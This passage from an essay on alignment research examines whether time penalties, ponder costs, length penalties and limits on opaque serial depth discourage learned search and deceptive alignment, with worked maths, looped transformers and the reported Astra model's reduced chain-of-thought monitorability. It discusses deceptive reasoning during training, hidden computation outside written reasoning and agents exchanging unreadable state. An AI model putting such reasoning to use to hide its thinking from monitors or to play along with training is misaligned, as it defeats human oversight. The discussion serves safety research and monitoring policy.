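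Such a proxy saves time. A robot that wanted a clean room would have to work out each time which actions would clean it, while the dust-collecting robot relies on the connection between collecting dust and a clean room that training has already found. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with human evolution. People care directly about food, company and avoiding pain. If they cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to reason that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

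If working with the full training objective takes a lot of computation, a time penalty could lead training to prefer a mesa-optimizer with a proxy that takes less, even if that mesa-optimizer would have scored worse without the penalty. Hubinger and colleagues therefore call the penalty a "double-edged sword", since it may make mesa-optimizers rarer but also make those that arise more likely to be pseudo-aligned. They don't estimate the size of either effect. The penalty may still be worth using, because a proxy-driven model has no reason to hide what it is doing, and testers can catch it if they think of a case where the proxy and the training objective diverge. It is not worth using if it is too weak to remove much search.

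### What a strong penalty does to generalization

A penalty strong enough to matter may also produce networks that handle new situations badly. In the extreme case, the fastest program is a lookup table of the training answers, which gives no answer to anything else. In Hubinger's less extreme example, a network learns to predict spheres bouncing inside a box. If the spheres in the training data collide only with their close neighbours, a program can save time by checking only those neighbours, but it will fail once the spheres mix. A preference for short programs would instead favour one general rule for any pair of spheres. Training data with plenty of mixing would remove the problem, but the designer has to know in advance that mixing matters.

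He also objects on the basis of double descent, a pattern in how networks of different sizes perform on new data. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019) recounts a finding by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues that the standard account of overfitting breaks down at about the point where a model is just large enough to fit its training data with no errors. As models grow, their performance on new data typically improves, then worsens as they approach this point, then improves again beyond it. Larger models take more computation, so choosing the fastest model that fits the data would mean choosing one at the worst possible size.

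This is a serious objection to penalizing size, but not to penalizing depth. Experiments on double descent usually vary a network's width, as a commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* pointed out, and widening a network without deepening it doesn't lengthen its chain of steps. Hubinger makes a similar reply to his own objection. He notes that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so a designer could probably penalize depth heavily without losing much performance. But a depth penalty hardly increases when a network tests many candidates in parallel. A size penalty would therefore do more to discourage search, though it is also more likely to harm generalization.

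Hubinger cites the human brain as evidence that a system can strongly favour speed and still be very capable. Brains have plenty of memory but perform serial steps slowly, so they should favour stored knowledge over long calculations. The example supports Hubinger's claim, but it also counts against penalizing running time to prevent search, since Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their main example of mesa-optimizers.

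Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, doubts that any feasible penalty would be strong enough when an AI learns to imitate people. Emulating a brain takes so much computation that a mesa-optimizer would add little to the total, so only an extreme penalty would rule it out. But changing a learner's preference for some solutions over others too much would make it unable to learn in practice, and an extreme penalty might also harm generalization. She considers Christiano's smallest circuits the most appealing version of the idea, but notes that it works only for inputs of a fixed size.

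### Whether ordinary training charges for time

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) roughly estimates the time that deception takes. He considers a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If it needs ten steps to decide that playing along with training serves its goals, it spends about 0.1% of its computation on that decision. He compares this with the saving from having a simpler goal, assuming that a concept such as honesty takes up at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

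Carlsmith concludes that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity. The loss grows if the model also has to keep checking whether it is safe to act on its real goals, and grows further if it actively undermines its developers while they are watching. But he warns that both effects could be negligible next to larger influences, such as how early developers stop training. He is also unsure how the estimate applies to networks that can do this reasoning in parallel with the task, or remember its conclusion. The two percentages measure different resources, and no one has worked out how many parameters are equivalent to one serial step under gradient descent.

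A shorter running time may be no advantage in an ordinary network. Critics point out that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time the designer has already fixed, rather than choosing among programs or circuits of different lengths. A network with 1,000 layers uses all of them on every input, whatever its parameters are, so training cannot select a faster program. Ten steps of deceptive reasoning hurt the network's performance only if it could have used those layers to do the task better. Common forms of regularization penalize large parameters, which is more like penalizing complexity than running time.

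This objection seems right for networks with a fixed amount of computation. Training such a network can't be relied on to favor speed, so a designer has to add that preference, either by letting the network decide how long to compute and penalizing each step, or by building a tighter limit on computation into the architecture. The conjectures about smallest circuits then have little bearing on the resulting network, because gradient descent does not search for the smallest circuit even when training favors smaller ones.

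Hubinger replied that one can easily restrict the formal arguments to algorithms of a fixed size, but this did not persuade the critics. In 2022 he had thought that favoring speed more would probably make systems safer, though perhaps less competitive. In this later exchange, he said he no longer believed that a preference for small circuits would get rid of deceptive alignment. It seemed to him far out of reach to find any prior that reasonably ruled it out, and he expected to learn more from experiments than from theory.

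## Setting a ponder cost or a length penalty

To penalize a network for running longer, a designer has to let it stop early and add a ponder cost to the training loss, a term that grows with every step the network takes. For language models that write out their reasoning before answering, the equivalent is a length penalty, which lowers the reward for long answers. Engineers developed both mainly to use computation more efficiently. They may also discourage learned search, depending on which inputs the network ends up processing in fewer steps.

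### A charge for each step

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a recurrent network update its state several times on the same input. After update $n$, an extra halting unit outputs a number $h_n$ between 0 and 1. The network stops at step $N$, the first step at which these numbers add up to at least 0.99. The remainder $R$ is 1 minus the sum of the numbers before step $N$. The network's answer is an average of its outputs at all $N$ steps, weighted by $h_1$ to $h_{N-1}$ and, for the last step, by $R$. The training loss for one input is

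$$\hat{\mathcal L}=\mathcal L+\tau\,(N+R),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the ordinary prediction loss and $\tau$ is the price of a step. If the halting unit outputs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops at step three with a remainder of 0.2, and the charge is $3.2\tau$.

The ponder cost includes the remainder $R$ because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and the number of steps $N$ changes only in whole numbers. Raising an early halting value shrinks $R$, and once $R$ falls to 0.01, the network stops one step sooner.

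An alternative is to penalize the expected number of steps, treating each $h_n$ as a probability of stopping. Graves tried this and found that networks exploited it. They set $h_1$ just below the threshold and kept later values at zero until the final step. Suppose $h_1$ is 0.98 and the network stops at step ten, where $h_{10}$ is 1. The expected number of steps is $0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 10 = 1.18$, so the network is penalized for 1.18 steps but runs ten. The tenth output has a weight of only 2% in the average, but the networks made their late outputs large enough to dominate it. A reader of *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* doubted that late steps could do this when they share parameters with early ones, but the steps in Graves's networks did share parameters.

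### A prior over stopping times

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the average of outputs with an average of losses. At each step the network gives a prediction $\hat y_n$ and a probability $\lambda_n$ of halting now, given that it has not halted already. The overall probability of halting at step $n$ is

$$p_n=\lambda_n\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j),$$

and the training loss is

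$$L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n\,\mathcal L(y,\hat y_n)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_G(\lambda_p)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $N$ is now the maximum number of steps, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. That term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the halting probabilities $p$ are from a chosen prior $p_G$. The prior is a geometric distribution with probability $\lambda_p$ of halting at every step, so its mean is about $1/\lambda_p$ steps. In use, the network halts at random according to $\lambda_n$ and gives only the prediction from that step, so making a late step's output larger has no benefit.

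Banino and colleagues present the second term as an incentive to explore different stopping times. It also contains a ponder cost. If we ignore the cut-off at $N$, the divergence equals

$$(\mathbb E[n]-1)\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda_p}+\ln\frac{1}{\lambda_p}-H(p),$$

where $\mathbb E[n]$ is the expected number of steps and $H(p)$, the entropy, measures how spread out the halting probabilities are. Each expected step therefore costs $\beta\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda_p}$. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.01, that is about 0.001 for $\lambda_p = 0.1$ and 0.023 for $\lambda_p = 0.9$.

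Both penalties are small. The network still failed a test of whether a list contained an odd number of ones when $\lambda_p$ was 0.9, the only setting at which it failed. Guessing on this test gives a loss of about 0.69, and two extra steps would have added less than 0.05, so solving the problem would have lowered the total loss. The failure therefore probably arose during training, with the network halting before it had learned to use more steps. With $\lambda_p$ at 0.1, it solved the test in about three steps, far fewer than the prior's average of ten.

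PonderNet also used less computation on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks. It solved them in 1,658 steps, compared with 10,161 for a similar network that used Graves's method. But a penalty during training doesn't limit how many steps the network takes later. When Banino and colleagues trained PonderNet on lists with up to 48 nonzero entries and tested it on lists with 49 to 96, its accuracy was almost perfect and the number of steps rose to about five.

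### Easy inputs lose steps first

Suppose that nine inputs in ten are easy and gain nothing after the first step. The tenth is hard, and its loss falls by 0.1 with each step, from 1.0 at step one to 0.1 at step ten, the last step allowed. With a charge of $c$ per step, the total for a hard input after $n$ steps is

$$1.1-0.1n+cn.$$

This falls with every step as long as $c$ is below 0.1, so the network runs for all ten steps on the hard input. If $c$ is above 0.1, it stops after one step.

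| Rule | Steps on an easy input | Steps on a hard input | Mean steps | Loss on a hard input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps on every input | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Charge of 0.01 per step | 1 | 10 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Charge above 0.1 per step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Charge of 0.01 and a limit of four steps | 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The ponder cost of 0.01 makes the network more efficient, cutting the mean number of steps by 81% with no loss of accuracy, but it would do almost nothing to discourage search. If the network searches at all, it probably does so on the hard inputs, which still get all ten steps. The only ponder cost that reduces the steps on those inputs also makes the network fail on them.

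The switch is sudden because the example assumes that every step reduces the loss by the same amount. If the loss on a hard input halved at each step instead, a penalty of 0.01 per step would stop the network at step seven, and a penalty of 0.1 would stop it at step four, where the loss is 0.125. A designer could then trade some accuracy for less computation. In both versions, the network continues as long as another step reduces the loss by more than the penalty.

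Graves's networks showed a similar pattern on the odd-or-even test. With a moderate ponder cost, the number of steps grew roughly in line with the difficulty of the input. When the ponder cost was too high, the networks took about the same number of steps on every input, and errors rose sharply on the harder inputs.

### Learned exits in language models

Ouro is a family of looped transformers, language models that pass their hidden state through the same layers several times before producing a token (a word or part of a word). In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that make up to four passes. A learned gate gives the probability of stopping after each pass. The loss resembles PonderNet's, but its prior is uniform over the four stopping points, so it does not penalize extra passes.

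The prior is meant to prevent a feedback loop. Later passes usually predict better, so without the prior, training would shift probability towards them. They would then count for more in the loss and improve further, until the model always used the last pass.

A second stage of training adds the penalty by teaching the gate to favour another pass if it would lower the loss by more than 0.005. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, this let the smaller model score 66% with an average of 2.5 passes, compared with about 67% with all four. But the argument for a time penalty depends on training replacing a search with rules of thumb, and this stage can only change when the model stops, because it trains the gate and freezes the rest of the model.

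Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) found in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* that Ouro's gate hardly distinguishes between easy and hard tokens. Nearly all tokens stop after the second or third pass, depending on the threshold. They attribute this to the prior, which applies to each token separately and pushes every token towards the same spread of stopping times. Applying the prior to the average over a training batch let small models stop early on commas and spaces and continue on other tokens. Ouro's published code also ran all four passes regardless of the gate's output, because later tokens might need the results. Mishra and colleagues changed it to reuse the latest available result, which cut computation by up to 30% with performance close to that of the full model.

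Their results also show that a few extra passes can raise scores substantially. On six tests of mathematics, science and programming, the larger Ouro reasoning model averaged 48.9% with two passes for every token and 62.1% with four. When the gate let about a fifth of the generated tokens go beyond two passes, the model averaged 58.5% with a mean of only 2.3 passes. As in the example with easy and hard inputs, most of the benefit of extra computation came from a small share of cases, and a small penalty would still allow the extra passes in those cases.

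### Unstable halting

The feedback loop can also work in the opposite direction. When Mishra and colleagues applied the prior at full strength from the start, their small models did all their processing in the first pass and barely changed the state in later passes. They avoided this by strengthening the prior gradually. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that PonderNet-style halting on binary addition was sensitive to the order of the training data and often collapsed to a nearly fixed stopping time.

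Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, attribute such problems to the gate controlling both when the model stops and, during training, how much each pass counts in the loss. They compared gates with a simpler method on arithmetic problems of up to ten operations. That method gave each pass a fixed weight during training, with more weight on early passes, and stopped once the model was confident of its answer. It reached 98% accuracy with an average of 1.5 passes. A simple gate trained with the same preference for early passes needed an average of 2.8 passes to reach 95%, and never reached 98%. Fitting a new gate to the finished model did not help, so training the gate and model together had probably damaged the computation itself.

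A low step count is hard to interpret because a network that stops after one step may have found a good rule of thumb, or its halting may have collapsed early in training. The designer should train several networks at each setting and check their accuracy on hard inputs separately.

### Penalties on written reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the text it writes before it answers. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and a length penalty reduces that reward for each token. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) writes the reward as accuracy minus a fixed penalty per token times length. The reward is then highest at the length where one more token raises accuracy by exactly the penalty for that token, the same rule as for a ponder cost. Accuracy is still rising at that length, so a fixed penalty always sacrifices some of it. The paper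 instead proposes rewarding length early in training and penalizing it only once accuracy has settled.

*DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, uses the simplest length penalty, cutting answers off at a maximum length. It reports reducing output by over 70%, with higher accuracy than all earlier baselines, and attributes the accuracy losses in previous work to poor reinforcement learning rather than to the simplicity of the penalty. However, *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs.

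Much of this research aims to preserve long reasoning on hard problems. In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) estimate how often the model solves each problem during training and penalize extra tokens most on those it usually solves. This shifts computation from easy problems to hard ones and improves accuracy on the hardest. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes other penalties with similar aims, including one that penalizes long answers less heavily and one that adjusts to the model's current accuracy.

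These methods make sense for saving money. To discourage search, a designer would want roughly the opposite, with the largest penalty on problems where long reasoning helps most, and would have to accept worse answers on those problems. A length penalty also counts only written tokens, so it does not penalize reasoning that moves into the model's activations.

### Choosing a charge, a limit or a rising budget

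Graves suggests that the penalty per step would be easier to choose if errors and computation were measured in a common unit, such as money. That would give the most economical penalty, which may be far too low to affect search. A designer who wants to affect search could instead raise the penalty until the network starts taking fewer steps on hard inputs, and record the accuracy lost at each setting.

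A hard limit can remove steps from inputs that a small penalty doesn't affect. In the table, a limit of four steps removes six steps from every hard input, while a penalty of 0.01 removes none. In most of Graves's experiments the limit was 100 steps, and the networks stopped far short of it, so it served only as a safeguard. Some methods combine a limit with a penalty. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a correct answer 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an overlong answer −1, then adjusts the reward for each correct answer by comparing its length with the average length of the other correct answers to the same question. Some pressure toward shorter answers therefore remains however short they become.

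*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes that the designer start with a low limit on the number of steps, train the network, and raise the limit slightly only if performance is inadequate. The honest program in the post's comparison is faster than the simple deceptive one, so it should be the first to perform well as the limit rises, and training can stop there.

The post also argues that developers already have a reason to keep budgets low. With a fixed amount of computing time, going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps per episode reduces the number of training episodes by a fraction $1/(k+1)$. The reduction is half when the budget goes from one step to two, but only a tenth when it goes from nine to ten, so the incentive weakens as budgets grow.

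The schedule works only if each increase is smaller than the extra time that deception needs. In the smaller Ouro model, one more pass adds 24 layers, while Carlsmith roughly estimated ten steps for deceptive reasoning, so a single increase could leave enough room for it. The budget also has to be large enough for the hardest inputs. If the designer in the example wanted a loss of 0.5 on hard inputs, the schedule would stop at six steps, and easy inputs would have five steps to spare unless a ponder cost removed them. If good performance requires search, the schedule will keep raising the budget until search fits.

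*Not All Tokens Matter* uses the opposite schedule, encouraging long reasoning first and shortening it later. A model trained that way might learn to search while long reasoning is encouraged, then keep a faster version of the search when reasoning is shortened. Starting with a tight budget therefore seems safer, though the post reports no experiment.

### Steps are not search

None of these experiments tested for learned search. They measured accuracy and the number of steps, passes or tokens. A drop in that count could come from less search, more efficient search or less of some other calculation.

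The closest evidence that a time penalty can lead networks to replace calculation with stored answers comes from another of Graves's tests, in which networks worked through chains of one to ten logic gates. With a low penalty, they made almost no errors. With a high penalty, they took a single step, and their errors rose abruptly on chains of more than five gates. Graves suggests that a network can learn the combined result of up to about five gates as one operation, but has to work through longer chains step by step. This would fit the argument for a time penalty, including the expectation of worse performance on problems too complex to store. But he inferred it from step counts and errors without examining the activations, and working through a chain of gates does not involve comparing options.

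## Limiting serial computation and memory

A ponder cost lets a network keep computing on any input where another step reduces the loss by more than the penalty for taking it, and those are often the inputs where search helps most. A designer can instead use the architecture to limit computation on every input. For a system that writes out its reasoning, this means keeping the computation between readable steps short and carrying no unreadable state from one step or episode to the next. A language model built this way can still search at length in its chain of thought, but it can do only a limited amount of search outside it.

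### How saved state helps a search

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a network's ability to save state makes mesa-optimization more likely. A search produces intermediate results, such as which options have been ruled out and which is best so far. A network that can store these results can resume a search where it left off and plan over longer periods. A network without memory has to finish the search in a single pass or start again.

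The Sokoban networks described earlier partly support this. The DRC, which keeps its memory between moves, solved more medium levels than the ResNet, which has no such memory, but plans could be decoded from both with probes. A network can therefore plan without memory between moves, at least in a game where the board shows everything the player needs to know.

Hubinger pointed out that a deceptive model could use memory that lasts across episodes to escape a penalty on running time. If the system can store memories only as text, people have some chance of finding what it has stored.

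### What shallow circuits cannot do

Complexity theory offers some support for limiting serial computation. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, cite a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis on Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential decisions with partly random outcomes. If some widely believed conjectures hold, circuits of reasonable size whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size cannot solve this planning problem in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would probably struggle to do much planning in one pass.

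Shallow circuits can do easier kinds of planning. For example, the graph-searching transformer described earlier can look 129 steps ahead with ten layers. The result on circuit depth also concerns how depth must grow as problems get larger, so it does not give the minimum depth a particular network needs to plan.

### Counting the longest unreadable chain

Counting layers is a poor way to measure serial computation, because "layer" has no fixed meaning and some layers do more in sequence than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break a network down into a circuit of simple operations. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path. The depth of a network that computes the function $f$ is

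$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ is any circuit that computes $f$ and $P$ is any path through it. The number of gates in $C$ may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, which rules out a giant lookup table. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes $f$ gives an upper bound.

To bound the opaque serial depth, the designer marks the points in the computation that people can read, such as the tokens a language model writes. An algorithm then works back from each of these points until it reaches another readable point, adding up the depth of the operations along the deepest branch. The largest total is the bound.

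Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which takes 2 steps.
2. In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights in parallel (1 step), adds the products (2 steps) and applies the activation function (1 step), which makes 4.
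3. The output multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total is 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise it only to 11, because each of the two sums would need one more step. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons would raise it to 13.

The same method gives an upper bound of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google, and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. These bounds are for the maximum text length, but halving that length would lower them by only 8 and 20 steps.

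Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds, although it overestimates the Gemma bounds by about 28%. The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token, and 11,268 for a Gemma model with a similar number of active parameters. The mixture-of-experts model has only 28 layers, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, it has 91 billion parameters in total, so a network can be large without being especially deep.

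### Where unreadable state can flow

Even an ordinary transformer carries some unreadable state from token to token. It stores intermediate results from earlier tokens, called keys and values, and uses them when it processes later ones. These hidden chains of computation stay short, because information that moves to a later token through attention also moves up a layer and can return to the bottom layer only through a written token. The rule against unreadable state therefore has to apply to state that can keep accumulating computation, rather than to all stored activations.

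The table shows how depth grows in several architectures, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the number of values in each activation vector, $T$ the number of tokens and $K$ the number of unwritten reasoning steps. The last column illustrates this growth with invented values, $L = 50$, $D = 4{,}096$, $T = 32{,}768$ and $K = 1{,}000$, and ignores constant factors.

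| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes readable tokens | $L(\log T+\log D)$ | 1,350 |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | $(L+T)\log D$ | about 394,000 |
| Latent chain of thought, which feeds the final hidden state back into the first layer instead of writing a token | $LK(\log T+\log D)$ | 1,350,000 |
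| Any model with unreadable memory that lasts across queries | No limit set by $L$, $T$ or $D$ | – |

Text diffusion models repeatedly revise a whole passage. If people can read each draft, the longest serial computation hidden from them is a single revision. But a draft may be much harder to follow than reasoning written in order.

### Which steps count as readable

These figures depend on what the designer marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point, and whether training pushed that information towards human-like text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second idea into a stricter rule that a developer can apply before training. A step counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

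- The model first learned to produce its outputs at that step by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Its outputs there still consist only of tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with a clear purpose. This excludes new tokens with no human meaning and blends of several tokens.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for something else, such as another model's activations.
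- Training does not send gradients back through the step, which could turn it into an arbitrary signal for later layers.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not violate these conditions, even if it garbles the text. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately allowed this because nobody can know before training how legible the text will stay. A low score on their measure, NLS depth, therefore doesn't guarantee that people can understand the reasoning.

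The measure also uses more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. With these gates, the bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 steps: 73 for each of 22 layers, 79 for each of the other four, and 32 for producing a token. This is less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for the same model. A depth figure is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others calculated the same way, and Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

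For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, hidden dimension $d$ and text length $S$, they give the approximation

$$\text{NLS depth}\approx L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\right).$$

For Gemma 3 1B this gives 1,976, close to the detailed count. Depth grows only logarithmically with width and text length, so it has risen slowly as developers have scaled up ordinary transformers. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth would double every three to four years on current trends, and they found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000.

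The measure can also count computation that has nothing to do with search. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeated normalization adds 12,200 steps, although each operation handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition. A developer could lower the model's score considerably by removing this arithmetic, without making search any less likely. The measure handles some recurrent networks better. Mamba usually passes a hidden state from token to token, but an equivalent parallel calculation is only moderately deeper than a transformer, so Mamba's NLS depth doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the text.

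### Looped models

Looped transformers such as Ouro gain depth by reusing their layers. The figures in the table come from an overview by Raschka, who writes about language-model architecture. A block here is one transformer layer, including its attention and feedforward parts.

| Model | Distinct blocks | Passes | Blocks applied per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026) | 22 | 2 | 44 |
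| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B (2025) | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| The 3.5-billion-parameter recurrent-depth model known as Huginn (2025) | 8, of which 4 repeat | 8 to 64 | 36 to 260 |

More passes do not always help. Nanbeige's developers found that more than two brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. Huginn's score on a common-sense reasoning test levelled off after about eight passes, though its mathematics and coding benefited from more. Raschka also describes experiments in which looping hardly changed how much a model could memorize but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. This is a reason to expect looping to favour search over stored responses, since it adds computation but little storage.

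Looping the whole stack of layers multiplies its opaque depth by the number of passes. The depth does not also grow from token to token as long as each pass keeps its own keys and values. If the passes share them, information from a late pass can enter an early pass at the next token, so depth grows with the length of the text. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing keys and values to save memory, but the model performed worse.

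The full-bandwidth transformer, which researchers proposed in August 2026, combines each newly written token with the final hidden state from the previous step and feeds both into the next pass. The model still writes text, but it also carries information between steps in hidden states that people can't read. In a 1-billion-parameter model, this shortened the written reasoning on a mathematics test without reducing accuracy. The shortening disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, and they did not test whether the shorter text reflected the model's reasoning less faithfully.

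### The Astra report

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra was a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping, but notes that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it and that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with more ordinary layers.

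A looped model can still write out its reasoning, and only the passes between tokens are unreadable. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) therefore overstates the change when it describes looping as replacing the written chain of thought and leaving the final answer as the only readable output. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates Pachocki's point with a four-layer network that runs its two middle layers three times. A token passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the network is as deep as an ordinary one with eight layers. On this view, a developer who accepts the ordinary eight-layer network has no reason to object to the looped one.

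The comparison with GPT-4 is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues add that later OpenAI models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem, which is that OpenAI might have set the number of passes low but be able to increase it easily. He asked whether the model would perform better with more passes, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether the architecture made it natural to increase depth greatly in future. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 forum post, explains why this matters even if a looped model and an ordinary one start at the same depth. Making an ordinary model deeper increases the compute needed for all its training, whereas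 a developer of a looped model might train it with few passes and add more later. Huginn's developers, for example, rarely used 64 passes in training, yet the model could make use of them afterwards.

Greenblatt's question is the right one for a designer to ask. A limit on depth should cover the largest number of passes at which the model works well, not just the current number.

Others worried about the precedent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

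Astra's reasoning did prove harder to monitor. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' did. This doesn't show that looping was responsible. Raschka notes that the decline in monitorability mostly coincided with shorter, less informative reasoning, which a more capable model might produce anyway. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is also consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

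### Reporting depth to outsiders

The dispute was hard to settle because outsiders could not check Astra's architecture. Days later, the AI safety organization Redwood Research published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), under which companies would report the approximate range of opaque serial depth across their most capable models. The range would cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, possibly without seeing the architecture, since interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers might be enough.

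Under the proposal, companies would also test what their models can do without written reasoning and publish a policy on architectures that could hide more of the models' reasoning. Reporting depth alone would leave gaps. For example, several agents might exchange parts of their stored keys and values, which could let them communicate in a form people can't read while adding little to the depth.

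Much of this builds on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that recommended developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring. Pachocki was one of its roughly forty authors. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the paper also asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results in system cards. TNW connects this request with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must report a model's evaluations and safeguards to the EU's AI Office before the model reaches the market.

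### What the limit costs

A depth limit that prevented looping could increase the compute needed for training. The September 2026 study *SMELT*, which Raschka summarizes, compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of parameters and memory for keys and values. It estimated that running the middle half of the layers twice reduced the training compute needed for a given loss by 6.8% to 18%. Giving up looping would therefore require about 7% to 22% more training compute. Kahn cites studies with larger savings, in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. But reusing layers mainly saves the memory needed for parameters, because every pass still takes computation.

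This is probably the better estimate for a developer choosing between the two designs, though it covers only two passes and models of up to 54 billion parameters. A developer could also keep some of the benefit by looping a shallower stack within the same depth limit.

According to Inc. Russia's summary of OpenAI's research, a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but its longer reasoning takes more computation. A length penalty would save money by shortening the reasoning that people can read, which would make monitoring harder.

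### How much search fits in one pass

Limiting a network's depth does little if a single pass is already deep enough for useful search. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute asked experts in circuit complexity about such limits. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, their shared view so far was that a bound on depth helps significantly only if it is very low. Irving called a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post interprets this as hundreds of layers, because existing models already perform more than 100 serial operations in a pass.

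Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, had proposed a much higher threshold. He would count a model as relying mainly on text if no unreadable path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. He estimated that GPT-3 performs about 400 in a forward pass, so it could run 250 passes between readable steps and still qualify.

The size of current models supports Irving's argument. Gemma 3 1B can take in 32,768 tokens, each represented by 1,152 numbers, or about 38 million numbers. The base-2 logarithm of that total is about 25, while the upper bound on the model's depth is 4,490, about 180 times as large. A theorem about logarithmic depth allows any constant multiple of the logarithm, so it cannot rule out substantial planning in a particular model of this kind.

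Limiting depth also restricts only serial search. The knockout tournament described earlier finds the best of about a million candidates in 20 rounds, so a sufficiently wide network could run many such tournaments in succession within a few thousand steps. The ten steps that Carlsmith allowed for deceptive reasoning would also fit easily. These calculations don't show that training would produce such computations, but trained Sokoban networks with far fewer layers than a large language model already form plans within a single forward pass.

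Researchers have begun to measure what language models can do without a chain of thought, for example by estimating the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete. The Astra post reports joint work on this measure in which models with only 1.3 times as many layers could complete tasks twice as long. If that relationship held, doubling the layers would multiply the task length by about six. The post gives the exact figure with little confidence because the models differed in other ways, and it predicts that extra passes will help less than extra layers.

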